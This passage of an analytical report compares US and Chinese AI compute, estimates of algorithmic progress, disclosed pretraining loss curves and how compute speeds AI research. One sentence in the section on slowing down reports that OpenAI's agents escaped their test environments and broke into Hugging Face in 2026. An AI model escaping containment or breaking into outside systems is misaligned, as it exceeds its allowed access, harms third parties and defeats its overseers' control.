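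Estimates for whole countries mostly give a smaller US lead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to trace where chips ended up. It estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips made in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a note from the Japanese bank MUFG that draws on earlier Epoch AI data, gives shares of 75 and 15 per cent, or 5 to 1. The research firm Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial*, compares compute installed in the United States with all the compute that Chinese companies can use, wherever it is. It expects a ratio of 6 or 7 to 1 in 2027 unless Washington enforces its controls much more strictly.

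These figures differ partly because they measure different things. If an American cloud company owns an Nvidia chip in a Malaysian data centre and a Chinese AI developer uses it, the chip counts as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. Such cases are common enough to matter because most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out. Epoch AI estimates that five American cloud companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but that figure doesn't show who was using the compute or for what. Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026).

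Comparisons between countries also depend on the unit used. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of their computing power, as the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported from Epoch AI's data in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Processing rate is an incomplete measure of power, because a chip running a finished model often spends its time waiting for memory. Its memory bandwidth, or how fast it can move data, may therefore matter more than how fast it can calculate. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times over a period in which its processing rate grew only 2.6 times. The gap between two countries can likewise change with the measure used, depending on which chips each has bought.

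| Estimate | What it compares | United States to China |
|---|---|---|
| Everlyn and colleagues | Electrical capacity of all data centres, not only those for AI, end of 2026 | About 2 to 1 |
| MUFG | Frontier AI compute by country, 2025–26 | 5 to 1 |
| Rhodium Group | Compute in the United States against compute available to Chinese companies anywhere, 2027 | 6 or 7 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | AI compute that ended up in each country since 2022 | 7 to 1 |
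| Pilz and Khan | Average of the five largest developers, December 2026 | About 10 to 1 (6 to 18) |

The top row comes from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which tracked more than 1,000 Chinese sites and found over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 in the United States. China is closer to the United States in buildings and electricity than in chips.

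The comparison between developers is probably the most useful one for judging the race to automate AI research, because a laboratory can do research only with the chips it can get. The national ratio is a better guide to how many people and businesses a country could serve with AI. The United States is well ahead on both measures, but the 10 to 1 figure covers only a handful of companies and does not measure the gap between the two countries.

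### Why nobody knows the Chinese total

China's figure is the least certain in these ratios. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* called the question unanswered in 2026 and tried to answer it in two ways, by adding up every chip China could have obtained and by working backwards from what its models would need. Published figures for China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, as Everlyn and colleagues note, partly because the biggest tenant and several of the biggest landlords don't publish accounts.

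Smuggling makes China's chips even harder to count. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in the country. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, including about 1.3 million that came by other routes. The total would be about 1.6 million with the low estimate for smuggling and about 2.9 million with the high one. If the American lead is 7 to 1 at the middle estimate, it would be almost 9 to 1 at the low estimate and less than 5 to 1 at the high one, before allowing for any other error.

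Trade records provide some evidence of chip smuggling into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Much of the difference has an innocent explanation. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first sent, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears in China's figures for trade with Taiwan but not in Taiwan's figures for trade with China. Many servers also contain no restricted chips. Prices are stronger evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues conclude that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5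 gigawatts have ended up in China.

Chinese developers can also use chips rented abroad, which don't count toward China's total. Rhodium Group estimates that if the United States stopped smuggling and unregulated renting, and withdrew its licences for H200 sales, the 2027 compute gap would double from 6 to 1 to 12 to 1. On that estimate, about half of the compute that Chinese companies would have in 2027 without these measures depends on American chips that Washington could try to cut off.

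### What Huawei can make

China is much further behind America in producing AI chips than in owning them. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire estimated that Huawei would make about one million AI chips in 2026, against 6.75 million for Nvidia. That is about 15 per cent of Nvidia's output by number, but under 3 per cent by computing power, because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful. If Huawei made two million chips, the share of computing power would rise to about 4 per cent, the figure Anthropic cited. Nine months later, Epoch AI separately estimated less than 4 per cent.

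Nvidia is not the only American supplier, so Huawei's output is an even smaller fraction of the American total. MUFG puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market above 80 per cent. If Nvidia's share of computing power is about the same, Huawei produces between 2 and 3 per cent as much computing power as the American chip designers together. This rough figure probably overstates Huawei's relative output, since Google and Amazon keep many of their chips for their own data centres and a market share based on sales may miss them. David Feith, in a paper for the Hudson Institute, cites IFP estimates of only 1 to 2 per cent.

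The estimates behind these percentages are uncertain. For 2025, the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make as many as 1.5 million processor dies that year but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked enough memory. It is also unclear who made the dies. TSMC produced nearly three million for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of American controls, and Huawei may have been using up that stock. If so, Chinese factories are less capable than Huawei's sales suggest.

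The quality of Huawei's chips is also in doubt. DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, performed about 60 per cent as well as an H100, a wider gap than the chips' specifications suggest. McGuire's middle estimate uses the top of the public range for 2025 and assumes that production more than doubles in 2026, so it is more likely to be too high than too low. Even if it is too low by half, Huawei still makes only about a twentieth as much computing power as Nvidia.

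One visible result is the size of Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI estimates has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China makes perhaps 3 per cent as much compute as the United States but holds 14 to 20 per cent as much, so it must be getting most of its compute from abroad, mainly through Nvidia chips that it bought legally or smuggled in.

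### Everyone else

All countries other than the United States and China together hold only about 18 per cent of AI compute by Epoch AI's import figures, and about 10 per cent by MUFG's, which put the European Union's share at less than 5 per cent. The Gulf states have little compute so far but are buying chips in bulk. The United States planned to sell 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates in 2025, which McGuire estimates would have had about half the total processing power of Huawei's production that year. Europe, the Middle East and Africa together have about 14 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds, and Asia without China has about 15, so both regions have much more data-centre capacity than their share of AI chips would suggest.

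## How much of AI progress comes from compute, and how much from better algorithms?

A tenfold lead in chips is worth less if a rival with better methods can do the same work on a tenth of the chips. Effective compute puts chips and methods on one scale:

E = C × A

C is the number of operations in a training run. A is the number of operations it would have taken to train an equally good model with the methods of some reference year, divided by C. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁵ operations to train a model that would have taken 3×10²⁵ with last year's methods. Then A is 3, and the run's effective compute is 3×10²⁵.

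Researchers measure algorithmic progress by tracking how much compute it takes each year to reach a fixed score. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example, in which matching AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. This method measures the saving without identifying its cause, so cleverer design, cleaner data and better settings all count as algorithmic progress.

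### Why estimates run from threefold to sixtyfold a year

The best-known estimate for language models is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) derived it in *Algorithmic progress in language models* by comparing how much compute 230 models needed to predict text equally well. Between 2012 and 2023 the gains added up to a 22,000-fold saving. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same decade, so on these figures it accounted for about 60 per cent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

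*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) later put the gain at about sixfold a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports that published estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year.

These rates have very different consequences. For the 10²⁶-operation run, which would cost about $225 million, the table shows the cost of matching the resulting model a year later if chip prices stayed the same. The last column assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has at the frontier since 2020.

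| Gain from algorithms each year | Cost of matching the model a year later | Time for the compute needed to fall tenfold | Algorithms' share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $75 million | 25 months | 41% |
| 6 times | $38 million | 15 months | 53% |
| 60 times | Under $4 million | 7 months | 72% |

The shares use logarithms because C and A multiply. If A grows threefold a year, for instance, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and the algorithms' share is log 3 ÷ log 15, or 41 per cent. Algorithms contribute more than half only when A grows faster than C, so a fairly small change in the estimate of A's growth can change which contributes more.

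The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different abilities. The threefold figure measures progress in predicting text, whereas *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts models' results on many tests onto a single scale. Since 2024, developers have greatly improved test results by training models to reason at length before they answer, and a measure of text prediction misses most of that improvement. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But a reasoning model also uses more compute each time it answers, so some of the compute apparently saved in training is used at inference instead.

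The best methods and the biggest budgets also tended to arrive together, so it is hard to tell from historical records which of them improved a model. According to Gundlach and colleagues, one attempt to correct for this suggested that the 22,000-fold total could be about ten times too high.

Distillation can push estimates the other way, because a student model may reach a high score with very little compute of its own. An analyst who counts only the student's training run will record a large algorithmic gain, because the count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. For leading companies' models, outsiders usually have to guess how much compute was used. If they guess too high, they will put A too low.

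The sixtyfold figure could still describe a particular ability over a short period, such as when reasoning models arrived. But it would be a mistake to extend it over several years or assume it applies to everything a model can do.

### How much comes from better data?

Data is easy to overlook in this debate because "better algorithms" suggests mathematics. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of data and algorithms. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a language model (its design and training settings) and a public collection of text. They then trained models on different combinations of the two, with compute budgets of up to 10¹⁹ operations. Combining a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, for example, shows the gain from better text alone.

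The oldest recipe came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and the newest from OLMo-2, an openly published one. The 2019 text was about nine billion word fragments from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public collections drew on the whole web, and their makers trained separate programs to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

Because the text varied, Patel and Han couldn't compare models by how well they predicted it. Instead, they used ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. The scores were noisy, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

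At 10¹⁹ operations, better data had the same effect as 12.0 times as much compute, and better model recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9 times a year. That is well below the usual estimate of threefold a year, though the tests and model sizes differ.

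Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on model design mattered little. They think its main contribution was to make very large training runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and many of the best-known innovations address these problems. Small runs don't have these problems, so tests at that scale don't show the benefit of solving them.

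Their result may also overstate the value of clean data. In a small model, junk takes up limited capacity that better text could use. A large model can absorb more text, and a developer who filters too strictly will run short and have to repeat the same text many times, which works worse than training on a larger but messier collection. Patel and Han compare early models to small sailing boats, which have room only for carefully chosen cargo, and recent ones to container ships.

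A frontier run uses about ten million times as many operations as the largest run in the study, so the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is a poor guide to the frontier. It is better evidence about small models, and it suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from finding and cleaning text.

Who can get the data also matters. Anyone can download a public collection, so gains from public data spread quickly. But synthetic data is written by existing models, which takes compute, so a company with more chips can produce more of it. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. If it helps little, they expect pretraining progress to stall, because developers can clean a fixed stock of text only so many times. They had no particular reason to expect this to happen.

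### Ideas that are worth more on a bigger computer

Some methods save the same proportion of compute in every run. Others save little in a small run and a lot in a large one, and researchers call these gains scale-dependent.

Gundlach and colleagues found evidence of such gains when they tried to account for the 22,000-fold saving. They took a small modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced its components with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Most changes from older to newer components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the step from the LSTM, an earlier design, to the transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so combining the results of such experiments can exaggerate progress.

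Allowances for other improvements, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold. That left a gap of almost 300-fold.

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, but 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. The researchers extended the trend to about 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated that an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM at that scale.

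Chinchilla scaling, a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more text, contributed another 3.7-fold gain. It replaced a rule that Kaplan and colleagues had proposed in 2020. The other improvements included in the calculation contributed a 2.6-fold gain. The total gain was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, which is within a factor of seven of the original estimate. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling accounted for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

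Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues credited the transformer with only about a fifth of algorithmic gains. But they noted that this estimate would be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute effectively.

A little algebra shows why such gains grow. A model's prediction error, after subtracting the part that no model could remove, falls roughly as a power of the compute used to train it:

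old method: error = a × C^(−α)

new method: error = b × C^(−β)

Setting the errors equal gives the compute that the old method would need to match the new one. Dividing that by the compute the new method used gives

A = k × C^(β/α − 1)

where k is a constant. If α and β are equal, A is the same at every scale and a small laboratory gains as much as a large one. If β is larger, A rises with C. Suppose that β is a quarter larger than α, which is only an illustration. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies A by 10^0.25, or about 1.8. A country with ten times as many chips would have about 18 times as much effective compute, even if both countries had read the same papers and used the same method.

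This makes it hard to divide the credit between chips and ideas. The transformer, published in 2017, was an idea, but much of its value appeared only as companies bought more chips. Without them, it would have looked like a useful but limited improvement. The chips would also have achieved far less without the transformer.

Even the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of models that get more and more compute but all use the same mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each fragment of text. Algorithmic efficiency, A, rises by about 63 per cent a year when the reference is an LSTM, but stays at 2 when it is an ordinary transformer. An analyst who uses the LSTM will therefore report rapid algorithmic progress, even though nobody has invented anything after the first model.

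This mostly supports the case for early investment. It implies that a chip shortage would also slow measured algorithmic progress, and that the largest developers gain the most from new methods. It also implies that a laboratory with little compute may overlook a good idea, since the idea may look useless until someone tries it in a large run.

But this evidence is a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the 352-fold figure is sensitive to small errors in the LSTM's rate of improvement. Researchers have spent years learning how to train transformers at scale and much less time on LSTMs, so part of the gap may reflect poor tuning of the LSTMs. The experiments also cover only methods invented by 2023, which leaves out most of the work on reasoning.

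Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the distortion from growing compute budgets is small over short periods. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3×10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, an apparent gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of the larger budget, the company could test the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget. If the old methods needed 2.5×10²⁵ operations to match that result, the gain from ideas alone would be 2.5 times.

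In that example, most of the gain remains. Davidson thinks companies compare their methods every few months, so their figures contain little of the inflation that builds up over a decade. He is guessing about how they make these comparisons, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. His argument is still a good one, because compute growth may explain much of the progress between 2012 and 2023 but little of the difference between this year's methods and last year's.

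### The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders had little direct evidence about recent frontier models until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of the company's pretraining results. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding advances in AI, and proposed that companies use that progress as a shared measure for safety standards.

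Loss and perplexity measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each fragment of text that actually came next. With natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero and a perplexity of 1. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to always choosing between two equally likely options.

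OpenAI tested 13 models on text from its own codebase. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model, the loss fell from 0.904 to 0.761. With natural logarithms, this means the typical probability given to the correct fragment rose from about 40 to 47 per cent. This seemingly small improvement accompanied an enormous change in the models' abilities.

Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own curve. The two companies' loss figures are not comparable because they were measured on different text. To compare abilities, Anthropic used its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports figures for both companies, some of which appear below.

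| Model | Company | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
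| Unreleased model, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so small differences between the companies mean little.

From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 predicted text much better than o3 but did much worse on the tests. Most of the improvement in o1 and o3 must therefore have come after pretraining, mainly from reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss.

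These gains came from more compute as well as better algorithms. Reinforcement learning is a method that researchers had to learn to use well, but it also takes a lot of compute, and companies spent more on it as it began to produce results. A loss curve leaves out both the gains and that spending.

Pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.029 in the 22 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by almost as much in the next seven months.

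This could mean that companies have found much better methods, perhaps with help from their own AI systems. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare chips in a short period. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve results from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of text.

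The explanation from gw fits the known history well and is compatible with faster research. But loss depends on both compute (C) and algorithms (A), so we can't tell from the curve alone how much of the recent fall came from bigger runs and how much from better methods. The capability index also sped up less than the loss did. A sevenfold acceleration in one measure is therefore weak evidence that AI progress as a whole has become seven times faster.

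### Did Anthropic change its mind?

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. This came with the news that most 2026 Claude models had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's *2028*, published that May, could easily lead a reader to conclude that progress comes mainly from having more chips, because it presented compute as the foundation of America's lead, with better algorithms following from it.

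Kaplan went further. 机器之心 reported that he thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research. But he called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

The two positions are compatible if the final run is considered separately from the compute used to develop it. Anthropic spent about $6 billion on compute for research and training in the first half of 2026. That would pay for about 26 runs of 10²⁶ operations at $225 million each. This estimate is rough because prices and chip efficiency vary, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for a single final run to account for most of the money.

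A company can keep its final training runs the same size while its total use of compute grows rapidly. Under the definition E = C × A, where C counts only the final run, all the improvement in its models will then appear as a rise in A. This is accurate for the final run but misleading about what the company paid for, because finding better methods also took compute. That algorithmic progress depends on compute matters a great deal to the argument for early investment.

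The answer also depends on the period. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that growth in compute contributed more than algorithms between 2012 and 2023. If compute for final training runs has grown more slowly since then while algorithms have improved faster, algorithms could easily have contributed more in recent years. Kaplan's claim is about those recent years, so it does not contradict the earlier estimate.

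The disclosure still calls for some caution, because "most" models may not include the largest ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the statement was consistent with the Mythos and Fable models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The 10²⁶ figure does include reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from Anthropic that backslashN cites, so it does not leave out a large second stage of training. But a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由时报, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), notes that Anthropic has not published which new algorithms it used or how much each contributed, so outsiders cannot check whether "dominated" is accurate.

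Anthropic seems to gain little by exaggerating here. Its disclosure supports lowering regulatory thresholds to 10²⁵ operations, which would bring more of its own models under the rules. The disclosure also weakens a simple version of the company's argument for chip controls, since a rival can more easily afford a smaller final training run.

Some outside evidence supports this. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses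 that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative.

Compute may explain much of Anthropic's acceleration even if training compute does not. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave too little weight to growth in the chips available for research. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic needed more chips for the research that improved its models, but not for the final training runs.

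The largest Chinese developers have enough chips to perform 10²⁶ operations in under two months, so they could complete the final training run for many of the 2026 Claude models if they knew the methods. An American lead in chips is therefore less of an advantage in the final run than in the search for better methods, and the advantage in that search lasts only as long as the results stay secret or work best on larger computers.

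## How does more compute turn into faster AI research?

A laboratory's chips speed up its research by running experiments that test ideas and AI systems that do part of the researchers' job. The case for early investment rests mostly on what happens once AI systems can do nearly all of that job, because whoever owns the chips could then add thousands of AI researchers in an afternoon.

A researcher with an idea for training models better usually tries it first on a tiny model, compares the result with the existing method, and repeats the comparison at larger sizes to see whether the gain lasts. Most ideas fail at some point in this process. A team with more chips can test more ideas at once, get each result sooner, and test the remaining ideas on models closer to full size.

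An AI researcher is a model running on chips, so the number a laboratory can run depends on how much compute it has and how much each one needs. If each needs ten chips, a laboratory that sets aside 100,000 chips can run 10,000 AI researchers. If those researchers find a way to run the model on half as many chips, the laboratory can run 20,000 without buying more. But their experiments also need chips, which come from the same stock.

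### How developers divide their chips

In September 2026 Anthropic published measurements of how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it uses its compute. Between 13 and 20 July, AI-driven research and development used about 12 per cent of the company's research and development compute, and safety work used about 6 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

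Anthropic spent about $6 billion on compute for research and training in the first half of 2026, or $230 million a week. If the July week was typical, AI-driven research took 12 per cent of that, or about $28 million a week. At $2 per chip-hour, this would pay for roughly 80,000 chips running day and night.

Anthropic also estimated that its Claude models "lead" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026). If the two figures cover the same kind of work, Claude leads about a quarter of the research with an eighth of the compute. People may be keeping the most expensive experiments for themselves, perhaps because a failed one costs millions of dollars.

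A developer could not free up much compute for faster research by shrinking its final training runs. Even at MiniMax, which seemed to devote an unusually large share of its compute to these runs, Denain and Wu found that the share falls to about 12 per cent when its Hailuo models are excluded.

The developer could instead use chips that serve its customers or belong to other companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest was running other companies' software. A country that crossed the threshold could therefore increase its research compute severalfold without making new chips, if the owners agreed or the government forced them to. This strengthens the case for owning chips early, whatever they are used for in the meantime.

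### What does a new idea cost to test?

Many of the ideas behind today's models needed surprisingly little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and noted how powerful the researchers' hardware was.

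The experiments in the 2017 transformer paper took about 4×10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. Repeating them all would cost about $90 at the prices used above for a large training run. FlashAttention, a 2022 method for moving data around a chip more efficiently, took about 15 times as many operations. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost none, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these nine still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which spreads a model over many chips, needed hundreds of times as much processing power as the transformer, but only for short tests.

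Barnett then estimated that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if no researcher could have used more operations than it took to train GPT-2, or if each developer had been limited to eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough hardware.

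Compute requirements are rising, though. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the power of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will take about 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s.

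Even that is within reach of a Chinese laboratory. DeepSeek has about 35,000 B300 equivalents. If its chips were no better than the older H800, they could do 10²⁴ operations in about 32 hours. But Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in successful papers, and a shortage of chips hurts most when experiments fail. Suppose that 19 ideas fail for every one that works, and that each takes as much compute to test. DeepSeek's whole fleet would then need almost four weeks to find one innovation, while OpenAI, with about fifty times the compute, would need half a day.

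That comparison is too harsh on DeepSeek. Barnett points out that researchers with few chips choose their experiments more carefully, stop bad ones sooner and look for ideas that take little compute to test. They can also read about other people's successes and skip the failed experiments. The count also errs in the other direction, because it leaves out the later work of proving that an idea still helps in a very large model, everything that closed laboratories such as OpenAI keep secret, and the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models.

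A country short of chips can still have good ideas and can probably reproduce most of other people's, but it lacks the compute to try many ideas at once and test the best ones at full scale. How much this slows its research depends on how quickly the value of extra experiments falls as it runs more of them.

### Why ten times the chips is not ten times the speed

A laboratory tries its most promising ideas first, so extra chips go to less promising ones. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Teams working side by side also repeat each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an exponent λ captures this duplication:

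speed of progress ∝ (research effort)^λ

If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress. If λ is below 1, it gives less.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. Since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9, the estimate implies that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so a laboratory would need about four times the compute to double its speed.

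The table applies the square root to the gaps between American and Chinese developers that Pilz and Khan estimated.

| Comparison | Compute advantage | Implied research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Parrack's example | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| OpenAI and Seed, the best-equipped Chinese laboratory | 5 times | 2.2 times |
| Average of the five largest developers in each country | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| OpenAI and DeepSeek | 50 times | 7 times |

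The bottom row is little more than a guess, because it extrapolates a single estimate from 3.5 to 50. Even the 10-fold row looks doubtful as a description of the past. If American laboratories moved 3.2 times as fast and kept everything they learned to themselves, Chinese models would fall more than two years further behind every year, but they have stayed within months of American models. Either the speed advantage is smaller or American results reach China quickly.

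Under the square-root relationship between compute and research speed, an extra chip adds about three times as much speed to a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute as it does to the leader. This supports keeping chips away from a rival more strongly than it supports the leader buying more.

These returns could improve after the threshold. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

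(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With a fixed human staff, ten times the compute gives 10^0.45, or about 2.8 times the progress, because there are too few people to find good uses for the extra chips. But if chips can also run AI researchers, ten times the compute provides ten times the labour as well, and progress rises tenfold before any loss to duplication. The second premise of the case for early investment, that compute will be worth far more after the threshold, therefore depends on how much AI researchers duplicate each other's work. They could reduce duplication by sharing every result instantly, but thousands of copies of one model might keep producing the same ideas.

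### Could the leader slow down and still keep up?

Parrack uses diminishing returns to argue that the United States could deliberately run frontier research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute that laboratories use for it, while continuing to sell AI to customers. Early investors rarely propose this. Parrack assumes that this "pacing" is good for safety and asks whether the country can tolerate the slowdown.

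With 3.5 times its rival's research compute, an American laboratory could match the rival's speed using 29 per cent of its own. If it used 57 per cent, twice the rival's total, it would still move about 1.4 times as fast. Parrack would put the remaining compute into safety and security.

Slowing down may delay progress less than it seems, because haste has caused delays too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Slower research would also give laboratories time to protect their secrets, and a lead of a few months is of little use if a foreign government can steal the model.

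Parrack thinks America's lead in compute, which the essay puts at 9 to 1 over China, matters more than its lead of a few months in research. If China had one unit of compute and America had nine, and each put half a unit into research, America would have 8.5 units left to run AI for its economy and armed forces and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

One objection is that China might pool its compute while American companies keep competing with each other. The five largest Chinese developers together have about 650,000 B300 equivalents. If they combined them, OpenAI's compute advantage over its nearest Chinese rival would fall from about 5 times to 2.8 times, and its implied speed advantage from 2.2 times to 1.7 times. Pooling would also stop the Chinese laboratories from repeating each other's experiments, so OpenAI's advantage would shrink further than these figures imply. China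 could go further and commandeer every AI chip in the country. That would give it about a tenth of the world's compute, or roughly what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, but Chinese companies would have no AI for as long as the arrangement lasted.

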